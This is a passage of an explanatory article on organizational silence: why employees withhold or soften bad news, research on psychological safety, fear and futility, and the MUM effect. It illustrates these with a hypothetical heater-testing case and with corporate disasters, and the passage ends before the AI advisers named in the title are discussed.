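# Organizational silence: why bad news fails to reach corporate leaders, and what AI advisers could change

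## What organizational silence is and how a warning travels upward

Organizational silence occurs when many members of an organization withhold information about problems from those above them. The term dates from *Organizational silence* (2000), in which Morrison and Milliken, two management scholars at New York University, argued that "powerful forces" in many organizations lead employees to hold such information back. A billing department shows organizational silence when nearly everybody in it knows about a billing error and talks about it at lunch, but nobody tells management. The term doesn't cover a single clerk who keeps quiet about the error because she dislikes her supervisor. Organizational silence matters in large organizations because executives see very little of the work directly. They rely on reports to make decisions, so they can't take account of a problem that the reports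 leave out.

### Voice, silence and lying

Researchers contrast silence with voice, which they define as voluntary upward communication of concerns, problems or suggestions meant to improve how the organization works. "Voluntary" excludes reports that the job requires. A technician who files a required test result exercises voice when she adds that she thinks the product should not ship. "Upward" excludes grumbling to colleagues. Morrison, in a later review summarized in Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, also excludes external whistleblowing, meaning a report to a regulator, a court or a journalist, whereas Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, treats whistleblowing as voice through an outside channel. The narrower definition is more useful for asking why leaders do not hear things, because a whistleblower may get the problem fixed, but the chief executive then hears about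 it from the regulator.

Knoll uses a definition of silence from Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, who came to the subject in 2001 while trying to understand harassment and abuse in the Canadian military. They define silence as withholding one's genuine assessment of the organization from people "perceived to be capable of effecting change or redress." An employee who has noticed nothing, or has no opinion, is not silent in this sense because she has nothing to withhold. The definition also covers somebody who complains to everyone except the one manager who could act.

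Lying is harder to separate from silence. A liar tries to plant a false belief, while a silent employee leaves in place one the leader already holds. But an employee who says "looks fine to me" about a plan she thinks will fail has, by ordinary standards, said something false. Knoll still counts spoken agreement that hides disagreement as silence, because it leaves the plan unchallenged and onlookers take it for real assent. Much of the distortion in a reporting chain is of this kind, made up of statements that are each true or nearly true but together mislead, whereas faking a test result is lying.

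A 2021 meta-analysis and six-month panel study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan challenged what most researchers had assumed for years, that silence is simply the absence of voice. As Psych Safety reports the results, how much people spoke up was linked mainly to whether they expected to have an impact, while how much they withheld was linked mainly to whether they felt safe. An employee can therefore make suggestions all year and never mention the one thing that frightens her, so a company can't measure silence by counting suggestions.

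In the same review, Morrison acknowledges a gap in the research. Scholars have tended to equate speaking up for the good of others with speaking up for the good of the company, and the standard questionnaires include no questions about raising fraud, harassment or other misconduct. There is much more evidence on ordinary operational problems than on crimes.

### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can admit errors, ask questions and raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. The usual definition comes from Edmondson (1999), who described in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* a team whose members believe it is "safe for interpersonal risk taking." She meant everyday risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help and looking incompetent to the people who decide on promotions and assignments.

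In Edmondson's earlier research on hospital teams, two nurses from the same hospital gave opposite accounts of what happens to someone who reports a medication error. One said that because the drugs are so toxic "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager." The other said, "You get put on trial!" Both worked under the same top management, so the difference lay in their teams. Edmondson therefore treats psychological safety as a property of a group, which its members come to share because they have the same experiences and see the same reactions. An executive who finds that one department speaks frankly learns little about whether other departments do.

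She also distinguishes it from cohesion, since members of a close-knit team may be especially unwilling to disagree with each other. Popular use has blurred the term further. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety* summarizes an article in which Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey say that psychological safety does not mean being nice, accepting every idea, shielding people from layoffs or excusing poor performance. Even people who feel safe may keep a concern to themselves because they think nothing will come of raising it, a belief known as futility.

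### From Hirschman to a theory of silence

The word "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who asked in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* what people do when a firm or an organization they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes leaving harder. Reflecting on the book later, he recalled having treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty is present, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money.

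Psychologists later added a fourth response, neglect, in which people stay but put in less effort. Knoll points out that every response except voice leaves the problem unreported. When members of the Canadian Forces saw mistreatment and resigned without reporting it, the mistreatment continued.

Hirschman's account of what people lose by complaining fits customers better than employees. A customer who writes to complain about a toaster loses an hour and the price of a stamp. An employee complains to someone with power over her working life. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin observe in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) that silence can be a sensible choice for someone who expects a manager to retaliate. Management writers had noticed this reluctance long before. In 1977, Chris Argyris described the games and norms that keep employees from saying what they know about technical and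 policy matters. But nobody had systematically explained why most people in so many organizations stay silent.

In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account for general readers, Morrison and Milliken trace organizational silence to senior managers' fear of negative feedback and to a set of beliefs that managers seldom state. People in general avoid criticism, dismiss it or attack whoever brings it. Managers find it even harder to accept from subordinates, whose criticism seems to them less accurate and more threatening than a superior's. The beliefs are that employees are out for themselves, management knows best, and agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

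Managers who think employees have little worth saying see no reason to involve them, so they centralize decisions. They also see little reason to set up surveys or other regular channels for employees' views, which might bring unwelcome news anyway. When staff object to a reorganization, these managers put it down to self-interest or misunderstanding, and when they do want an opinion, they ask someone who is likely to share their own.

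Employees then discuss what they have seen. If someone dissents in a meeting and soon afterwards misses a promotion, the two events may be unconnected, but colleagues conclude that she was passed over for speaking up. They take two or three ignored suggestions as proof that management ignores them all. Such talk produces what Morrison and Milliken call a climate of silence, the shared perception that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. It can form even if no manager has punished anyone. It also reinforces itself: employees who feel shut out become less committed, which confirms managers' low opinion of them, and top managers may read the silence as consensus. Morrison and Milliken expected the pattern to be stronger where the top team has worked together for years, where the hierarchy has many levels and where the company competes mainly on low cost.

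This article was theoretical, and evidence for the whole chain is still thin. Two decades later, Knoll found that researchers had mostly studied individuals and teams, leaving the organization-level sequence largely untested. Knoll, Neves, Schyns and Meyer tested part of it with 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations. According to the abstract that Info4Practice (2020) posted, a whole team or organization can share beliefs about the risks of speaking up, as the theory requires. That finding does not establish whether managers' fears create those beliefs.

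Morrison and Milliken also suggested that managers from cultures with strong deference to authority would feel especially threatened by criticism from below. Evidence for this is mixed. A 33-country study that Psych Safety describes linked such deference to more silence out of resignation and to protect others, but found no link with silence out of fear.

### From the workbench to the boardroom

The theory of organizational silence deals mainly with why people do not speak up. In many disasters someone did speak up, but the warning failed at a later stage, so it helps to know who stands between the person who notices a problem and the person who can act on it.

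Large companies share a basic structure. Staff do the work, and supervisors and middle managers direct them and report on them to executives, who are led by the chief executive. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. Most directors of a large listed company have other occupations, meet several times a year and know the business largely through papers that the executives prepare. An outside regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration for American aircraft, can demand information by law, but in practice it relies heavily on what the company submits. A layer is a level of management that a report passes through on its way up.

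Suppose a company makes electric heaters, and a test technician named Ines leaves forty of them running over a weekend. By Monday, the safety switch, which should cut the power when a heater overheats, has stuck in three of them. All forty passed the official eight-hour test.

Ines must first see this as something to raise, when she could easily dismiss it as an odd result from a test nobody asked for. Knoll borrows the term "latent voice episode" for the moment when a person realizes they could speak up. Ines then has to decide whether to do so, with the launch five weeks away and the memory of how people treated the colleague who delayed the last one. Even someone who decides she should speak up may lose her nerve or not know how to put it.

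She does email her manager about "some variation in cut-off behaviour on long runs, possibly worth a look," but she leaves out the number three and any mention of fire.

Her manager has to fit nine projects on one slide and writes "heater: testing complete, minor open items." The following week, a product review committee with members from engineering, manufacturing and customer service reviews the open items. The heater met the eight-hour standard, so the committee files the switch under durability, for review after the launch. If it had filed the switch under safety, the launch would have stopped. The chief executive receives a list of thirty projects with a green mark beside the heater. She asks whether anything could hold it up, and the head of engineering, in good faith, says no. The board reads in its quarterly papers that the heater will go on sale in October.

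Nobody in this story lied, and at least two people could truthfully say they had passed the problem on. An anonymous hotline might have helped Ines to be blunter, but the committee could still have chosen the wrong category after hearing the bluntest possible account. Real warnings are less orderly than this one. Some begin with a customer's complaint or an accident report, and others circulate among departments for years without moving up the hierarchy.

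The "top" that a warning must reach is whoever has the authority to act on it, which depends on the decision at stake and differed across six well-documented cases. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, and the senior NASA officials who approved the flight had not heard that a contractor's engineers had argued the evening before against launching in the cold. When Columbia broke up on its return in February 2003, the people who had most needed to be warned were the managers running the mission, who knew that foam had struck the wing but did not consider it a danger to the crew. At General Motors, engineers and lawyers handled reports connected with a defective ignition switch for about a decade before the recalls of 2014, while the top executives remained unaware of the defect. Nokia, once the world's largest maker of mobile phones, lost its lead to the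 iPhone and Android while its top managers were getting an overly optimistic picture of its software. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and led shareholders to sue the directors over how the board had monitored safety. At Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, the obstacle was the founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors. Employees who doubted the tests had to go past her to the board and eventually to regulators.

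## Deciding whether to speak: fear, futility and unwritten rules

An employee who notices a problem has to decide whether to raise it with someone who can act on it. In its simplest form, the decision is a comparison of two expected values. She speaks if

*p* × *B* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that speaking will make a difference, and *B* is how much she would value that difference. *q* is her estimate of the chance that someone will punish her for speaking, and *C* is how much the punishment would harm her. Punishment can mean anything from dismissal to a colder tone in meetings. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* compares the choice to this kind of calculation, which psychologists call subjective expected utility because it rests on the employee's own estimates, right or wrong.

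Ines, the technician who found that the safety switch had stuck in three of her forty heaters, might think that speaking up has a one-in-ten chance of delaying the launch, which would be worth 10 to her in peace of mind. She might also see a one-in-five chance that her managers would hold it against her, a loss of 8. The expected benefit of speaking would then be 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the expected loss 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so she would keep quiet. She would speak if a new manager halved the risk to 0.1, which would cut the expected loss to 0.8. She would also speak if the risk stayed the same but her chance of delaying the launch doubled to 0.2, which would raise the expected benefit to 2.

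Fear and futility are therefore separate routes to silence. A frightened employee has a high *q* or a high *C*. An employee who thinks speaking is futile has a *p* close to zero. Promising to protect her changes little, because even without any risk she would spend half an afternoon writing an email from which she expects to gain almost nothing.

The company has far more at stake than Ines. If a recall after a house fire would mean a loss of 10,000 in the same units, a one-in-ten chance of preventing it is worth 1,000 to the company. Ines stays silent to avoid an expected net loss of 0.6. Her silence can be sensible even when it is ruinous for her employer, because she carries the whole risk of speaking and receives hardly any of what it would save. Edmondson opens her 2018 book with a starker example, which Psych Safety's *The Fearless Organization* summarizes. A neonatal nurse puts a premature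 baby's health at risk by saying nothing about a medication the baby needs, because challenging the treating physician could lead to an unpleasant exchange.

Few people weigh the matter this calmly. Frightened people more readily remember things that fit their fear, so they tend to overestimate *q*. According to Psych Safety's *Silenced by Fear*, Kish-Gephart, Detert, Treviño and Edmondson argued in a 2009 article that people deliberate only when the fear is mild and they have plenty of time. Otherwise silence is closer to a reflex, and after enough repetitions it becomes a habit that needs no new scare. The formula is therefore best read as a list of what pushes people towards speech or silence, since it describes their actual thinking poorly.

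### What employees keep to themselves

To learn which risks employees have in mind, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. The interviewees worked in consulting, finance, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. About half were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% said they were not, and the rest would speak only to certain people or about certain subjects.

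The most common subject of silence was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. One consultant described a coworker who went to the opera for about three hours one day. Her team could see who was not doing the work, but they knew he was a favourite of their boss. Thirty-five percent had kept quiet about faulty processes, the company's performance or an idea for improvement, and 27.5% about pay. A fifth mentioned ethics or fairness, and 17.5% harassment or abuse.

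Most interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason for not speaking up | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
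| Poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% |

More people mentioned being labeled or damaging their relationships than mentioned losing a job or a promotion. One woman at a consulting firm said she worried about whether she would "become an outcast in the family," not about promotion. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin used such answers to describe what employees expect to happen to a "troublemaker." Colleagues trust her less and leave her out of discussions, so she has trouble getting their cooperation. Her work then suffers, and so does her career. A company can forbid managers to fire people for raising concerns, but it can't easily make colleagues cooperate with someone who has spoken up.

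The 85% is a rough figure. The invitation explained what the study was about, so people with a relevant experience may have been more likely to volunteer, which would raise the figure. Milliken and her co-authors suspected the opposite bias, since MBA students probably like to think of themselves as people who speak up. They also warned that their interviewees were young and fairly inexperienced. But rank and education may matter less than one would guess. Detert, Burris and Harrison found no difference by gender, education or income in how much 439 full-time employees withheld, according to the summary *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*.

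A feeling of powerlessness seems to matter more. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Morrison, See and Pan in which feeling powerless played a key role in employees' silence. Two were surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. The third was a laboratory experiment, which is rare in this field, where most research relies on questionnaires.

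### Unwritten rules

Some employees stay silent even though nobody has threatened them and their manager seems approachable. Detert and Edmondson traced this to beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate (*Implicit Voice Theories*, 2011). In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs made people reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to test whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

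According to a reader's notes, *Implicit voice theories* (2012) identifies five beliefs that discourage people from speaking up. The first is that the boss identifies with whatever an employee wants to criticize, so criticism of a form is criticism of the person who designed it. Three others are that employees need solid data or a solution before speaking, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, and that they shouldn't embarrass the boss. The last is that speaking up has bad consequences for the speaker. Together, these beliefs helped explain silence that other known causes did not.

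The rules would leave Ines very little room to speak. Her manager may have chosen the eight-hour test, so questioning it could mean questioning him. She has three stuck switches but doesn't know why they stuck. The product review committee would want to hear about them, but telling the committee would mean bypassing her manager, and raising the problem in a meeting with his superior would embarrass him. She can think all this in a second or two, or without being aware of it.

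Each rule makes some sense. Managers do prefer complaints that come with evidence, for example. But the demand for solid data does most harm to early warnings, because the data usually aren't available until the damage occurs, and the rule against bypassing the boss does most harm when the boss is the problem. Employees who obey a rule never find out whether it was true, so they can keep following it after the manager who gave rise to it has left.

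People may bring the rules with them from earlier jobs, or from school and home. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, describes them as self-protective beliefs that employees have internalized over time from dealing with authority. A workplace can also have shared rules of its own. In a study of 129 teams, Knoll, Neves, Schyns and Meyer found that shared rules helped explain people's motives for silence, even after accounting for how open the manager was and how welcoming the organization seemed. Managers may be able to weaken these rules. In the same data, the rules partly explained the link between a team manager's openness and motives for silence, as one would expect if openness weakens them. However, the study did not track whether anyone reported particular problems.

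*What You Still Can't Say at Work* (Detert, 2025), an article for managers in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, starts from the premise that most people know what can't be said in their organization.

### When everybody already knows

Of the 34 interviewees who had kept something back, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and were just as uneasy about raising it. Widely known problems may not surface sooner, even though more people could report them. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *The voice bystander effect*, found that the more widely employees thought an issue was known, the less willing each of them was to take it to management. The name comes from the bystander effect in emergencies, where a driver stranded on a busy road may wait a long time because every passing motorist assumes that another will stop.

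Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes three studies. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. A survey can't show that shared knowledge causes the reluctance, so the researchers added two experiments, one with 163 undergraduates and one with 440 working adults. The effect remained in all three studies after they allowed for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking would make a difference. The decision to speak therefore depends on how far a person feels that speaking is her job, as well as on the comparison of *p* × *B* with *q* × *C*. Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger where colleagues get on well with the manager, because each can then easily assume that another will mention the problem.

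A warning can still get through when each person is less willing to give it. Suppose somebody who alone knows of a fault would report it half the time. If five people know and each reports it independently with a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, which is higher than with a single witness. If each person's probability falls to 10%, the chance drops to 41%, below the single witness's 50%. The outcome depends on how steeply willingness falls as more people know, and if colleagues take their cue from each other's silence, a report is less likely than this arithmetic suggests.

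### The evidence on psychological safety

Edmondson came to psychological safety through an unexpected result. In the early 1990s she joined a project on medication errors at two urban teaching hospitals, expecting well-led units to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* reports that trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units over six months, using patients' charts, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit and its leadership. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and rates tended to be higher in units with better-rated nurse managers. The correlation was .74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

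Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units reported more of their errors. Several details support her. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership. The strongest evidence, in a note to the paper, is that errors known only because staff reported them correlated .79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that the investigators also found in the charts, where willingness to report matters less, the correlation was .31 and could easily have been due to chance.

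With eight units, though, even a correlation of .74 is very imprecise. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .07 to .95. The correlation for the survey's direct measure of willingness to report was in the expected direction, at .55, but didn't meet the paper's threshold for significance. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors staff made from the errors anybody detected, so her data can't establish whether open units also made fewer mistakes.

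Her larger 1999 study covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Team members rated their own psychological safety and their "learning behavior," which included asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. People outside each team, such as its internal customers, also rated its behaviour and performance. Safety accounted for 63% of the differences between teams in learning behaviour when members rated both, but 35% when outsiders rated the behaviour. Part of the drop may be because outsiders see less of a team's habits, and part is probably because contented teams rate themselves highly on everything.

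Edmondson reasoned that someone with a mistake to admit must believe that the others won't reject her and that the team can do something useful with the information. The second belief is the opposite of futility. In the members' own ratings, it did not help predict learning behaviour once she had accounted for the first belief, safety. In outsiders' ratings, both beliefs predicted learning behaviour. Learning behaviour explained about a quarter of the differences in performance as outsiders judged it, and safety had no additional effect on performance. Because she compared teams with each other, she could not rule out that teams feel safe because they discuss errors successfully.

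### Fear compared with futility

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who pooled 162 papers and ran a panel study, provide the best evidence on whether fear or futility matters more, and the answer differs for voice and silence. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* reports that people who spoke up more withheld only slightly less, with a correlation of −.15. If silence were the absence of voice, the correlation should be close to −1. Of the variation in voice that their analysis could predict, the belief that speaking has an impact accounted for 67% and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and impact for 11%. Much of the variation in both voice and silence remained unexplained.

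This seems to conflict with the simple comparison, in which a lower risk and a greater chance of impact are interchangeable. But while an employee either speaks or stays silent on any single issue, over six months she faces many issues with very different stakes. Suggesting a better order form carries almost no risk, so her decision depends on whether she thinks anyone will adopt it. Reporting that her director has inflated the sales figures might carry a 0.6 risk of losing 50, for an expected loss of 30. If stopping it is worth 10 to her, she will stay silent even if she is certain of success.

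*Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (2021), by Sherf and his co-authors, offers a different explanation. It draws on the theory that people have one motivational system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats, and attributes voice to the first and silence to the second. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one, a manager who acts on every suggestion may get many more suggestions without hearing about the sales figures.

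The panel study also gives better evidence of cause and effect than a single survey would. In its monthly measurements, beliefs about safety and impact predicted later silence and voice, but silence and voice did not predict later beliefs. Something else, such as a reorganization, could still have changed both the beliefs and the behavior.

Hao and colleagues (2022), in *When is silence golden?*, pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees and likewise found that silence and voice have different predictors. This is not fully independent confirmation, because they probably drew on many of the same studies. Rosen, in *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, cites their paper as evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. In the 2003 interviews, futility was a little less common than worries about labels and relationships. Neither ranking is secure, because habitual silence that began with fear can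 look like resignation on a questionnaire. For example, an employee who sees no point in speaking up may be someone whom a manager humiliated years ago, and who no longer feels afraid because she no longer tries.

Employees learn from experience whether speaking up is futile. Rosen notes that people whose ideas win support speak up more afterwards, while those whose ideas managers reject speak up less, though a considerate explanation softens the effect of rejection. She adds that researchers know far more about what gets employees to speak up once than about what keeps them doing it.

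Raising problems also seems to be harder on people than offering ideas. According to Psych Safety's summary of Morrison's 2023 review of the field, pointing out a problem makes people more anxious, whereas making a suggestion makes them prouder. But staying silent is also linked to burnout. In an analysis by Sherf and his colleagues, burnout was related mainly to how much people withheld and hardly at all to how little they spoke up. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a more recent meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 people, found an overall correlation of .36 between burnout and more silence or less voice. Withholding may wear people out, or exhausted people may lack the energy to argue.

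### How far to trust these findings

Nearly all of this research asks people about their own silence. There is no easy substitute, because an observer can't count the concerns people keep to themselves. But when the same person rates her safety, her silence and her burnout on one form, a bad week can worsen all three ratings and make them look more closely related than they are. The gap between 63% and 35% in Edmondson's teams gives some idea of how much the source of a rating can matter.

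The best-known field studies also come from a narrow range of settings: two hospitals, one manufacturer, one electronics company and the students of one business school. The 33-country survey of deference to authority suggests that the relative importance of fear and futility as reasons for silence may differ between countries, so a company that copies a programme from headquarters to a foreign subsidiary may address the wrong reason there.

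Researchers also dispute whether a workplace can have too much psychological safety. In the five studies reported in *The limits of psychological safety*, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that people performed the core tasks of their jobs better at moderate levels of safety than at low ones, but that performance declined at high levels. The decline was smaller where people held each other collectively accountable. Peter Cappelli's example, in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, is a nurse giving medicine, who should follow the protocol exactly and not try something new. Edmondson had raised a similar possibility in 1999, writing that learning behaviour takes time and might reduce efficiency in highly routine work.

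Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* objects that the downturns are very small and statistically unverified, that they occur in a part of the range with little data, and that nursing is not routine work. The website exists to promote psychological safety, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms can be checked and the first two are serious.

A different study is harder to dismiss. It followed 545 New York City public schools through three annual surveys, with more than 170,000 responses from teachers. Psych Safety's *When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* reports that schools with more psychological safety were, other things equal, less likely to meet their federal performance targets, and schools where teachers felt more accountable were likelier to meet them. The best results over time went with relatively low safety and high accountability,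 which surprised the researchers. They suggest that without accountability, people may talk freely about matters that do nothing for the work. "Low" is relative here, since none of the schools in the low group were places of real fear. The argument continues, and a 2026 paper by Cangiano carries the title *How safe is too safe?*

These results matter less than they first appear to for a leader worried about missing bad news, because they concern how well people carry out their tasks rather than whether they speak up. A school can meet its target while its teachers keep quiet about a colleague who mistreats pupils. Cappelli's nurse can give the drug exactly as the protocol requires and still tell someone that she thinks the dose is wrong.

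## Softening the message: how people word bad news for a superior

When Ines emailed her manager about the heaters, she described three stuck safety switches as "some variation in cut-off behaviour on long runs." An employee who decides to speak can soften bad news in many ways, such as waiting until Friday, putting the problem in the last line of a long message, or leaving out the number that would alarm the reader.

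### The MUM effect

People are reluctant to deliver bad news, and they pass it on less often, later and less fully than good news. The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages." Earlier studies had suggested that people sugar-coat bad news, but had not ruled out other motives, such as wanting to make a good impression on the recipient. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted a messenger who had no history with the recipient, no part in the news and nothing obvious to gain or lose by delivering it.

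The participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While each one worked, a second experimenter came in and announced that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home immediately. Half the time the experimenter said there was very good news for him, and half the time very bad news. Both experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester. A little later, an assistant posing as Lester walked in so the researchers could see how much of the message the participant would tell him.

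*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment in which 35 of 36 participants told a man that there was a message for him. When the news was good, 82% also told him so. When it was bad, only 26% did, even after he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on, so the bad-news group had not simply decided that it was somebody else's job. Most of them gave him an accurate message but left out the most important part, that the news was bad.

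In a 1972 follow-up, participants sat in a waiting room with two other people, one of whom was expecting news. The news arrived after both had left the room, and then one of them came back. When the person expecting the news returned, all participants passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85% of participants passed on the whole story.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) cites a study of an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. In one of Dibble's own experiments, 114 people had to give a stranger a high, medium or low test score. The lower the score, the longer they waited and the more reluctant they felt. People therefore seem to speed up good news as well as delay bad news, so a manager will tend to hear about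 a success before a failure on the same day.

A clear duty to deliver the news may weaken the effect. Head and colleagues asked 35 students to play middle managers who had to tell supervisors whether the company had approved the supervisors' budget requests. The researchers expected the students to send refusals by memo, but the students most often delivered them face to face. However, they were reporting to subordinates and had been told to pass on every decision. People who deliver bad news quickly may also still soften it. In a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher, superiors gave feedback faster when a subordinate had performed badly, but Dibble cites the same experiment as evidence that people make negative information sound better than it is.

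### Why people keep mum

In 1975, Tesser and Rosen listed six possible reasons why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. The messenger may feel guilty, fear that the recipient will think badly of her, or dislike having to act solemn. She may not want to spoil the recipient's mood, or may assume that he wants to hear only good news. She may also be unsure whether it is her place to tell him. Most later research has compared two explanations, concern for the recipient and concern for the messenger's own image. The difference matters to managers because a promise not to blame the messenger does not help an employee who is trying to avoid upsetting her boss.

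Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested the two motives against each other in 1987. Participants had to tell an actor posing as a test-taker whether he had excelled at or failed an apparent intelligence test. Only some of them believed he could see them. If people hesitate because bad news is painful to deliver, they should hesitate over a failing score whether or not anyone is watching. Participants who had a failing score to report and thought they were visible took longer than the other three groups, which all took about the same time. Bond and Anderson concluded that the hesitation is largely a public display by people who don't want to seem callous.

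Dibble objects that the messenger and the recipient were strangers, who have little reason to care about each other's feelings, and that people sympathize less with someone they can't see. So he compared strangers with close friends in another experiment with 165 participants. People protecting their own image should be quicker to tell a friend, who already knows them well, while people protecting the recipient should be slower. Bad news again took longer than good news, but friendship made no difference, so the experiment did little to show which motive explains the delay.

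*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders in every city except Madrid returned fewer cards with bad news than with good news. Their reluctance is harder to explain as a public display, because they had no audience and no relationship with the person named on the card.

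Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam result, and that the friend then asked whether they knew it. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 for a failing score and 2.27 for a passing one. Whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email made no difference. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance most strongly, with a standardized coefficient of .79, compared with .12 for fear of blame. Fear of seeming insensitive did not significantly predict it. However, the students were describing what they would feel in an imagined situation, and Bond and Anderson had distrusted such answers because people like to present themselves as kind.

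Both motives are probably real, and which is stronger depends on who is listening. Doctors often play down a diagnosis because they fear the patient will lose hope, according to *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice*. An employee may feel similar concern for a boss who has spent two years on a product. But a boss, unlike a patient, can decide on an employee's promotion, so fear for oneself should be a stronger motive at work than in Dibble's imagined friendship.

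When Dibble coded video recordings from the friends-and-strangers experiment, he found that messengers questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. An employee can do the same by calling her figures preliminary or mentioning that the sample was small. Ines, who had tested forty heaters, could easily have added that forty wasn't many.

### Disliking the messenger

Messengers have some reason to worry. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments showing that people dislike those who bring them bad news, even when the messengers are plainly not responsible for it. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes one in which a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable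 than winners did.

In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit at which one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and another scheduled their next appointment. When the result was bad, their liking fell only for the nurse who delivered it. A separate experiment showed that disliking a person who brings bad news differs from disliking someone for saying something one disagrees with.

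John and colleagues think people dislike messengers partly because they want to make sense of chance events, and so attribute intentions to whoever is closest. In one experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main *Wall Street Journal* headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think the researcher who told them had been hoping they would lose. In other experiments, participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and less when they knew the messenger meant well.

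The stakes in these experiments were small or imaginary, and the messengers were strangers. A manager who has worked with Ines for six years has better evidence about her motives than a participant has about a research assistant's. Still, an employee is seldom as obviously innocent as someone reading out a number. Five weeks before a launch, for example, Ines ran a test that nobody had asked for. One of the experiments also found that people judged bearers of bad news less competent, which could hurt an employee more than being disliked.

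The finding about surprise implies that each reassuring report gives an employee more reason to send another. If she has sent cheerful reports for six months, the truth will shock her manager, and he is likely to react worse than he would have at the start.

### Ambition and trust

Most MUM experiments involve people of equal standing. In a study of industrial managers published in 1962, William Read compared what subordinates and their superiors considered the subordinate's most serious problems at work. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed, especially where the subordinate did not trust the superior. The disagreement doesn't prove that anyone hid problems, since two people can honestly rank them differently. In laboratory experiments in the 1970s, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts found that people choosing what to pass on held back more unfavorable information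 from a superior they distrusted.

In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani anonymously surveyed more than 300 employees from eight ranks of a large public utility. They asked about four ways of distorting a report: passing on only some of the information received, stressing some parts while shortening others, withholding useful information, and actively changing it. According to The Decision Lab's summary, employees distorted reports less when they trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor supportive. Employees who were unsure what their job required distorted reports more. Some of them may have left out problems because they did not know that reporting them was part of the job.

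Much of the distortion can come from wording. In 1993, the psychologist Fiona Lee found that people in hierarchies often deliver bad news but try to soften it, for instance by stressing friendliness. An employee who expects a project to be late might say, "You've probably thought of this already, but could we take another look at the March date?" A manager who already suspects a delay will recognize the warning, but others may take it as a routine scheduling question.

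### Biased reports on software projects

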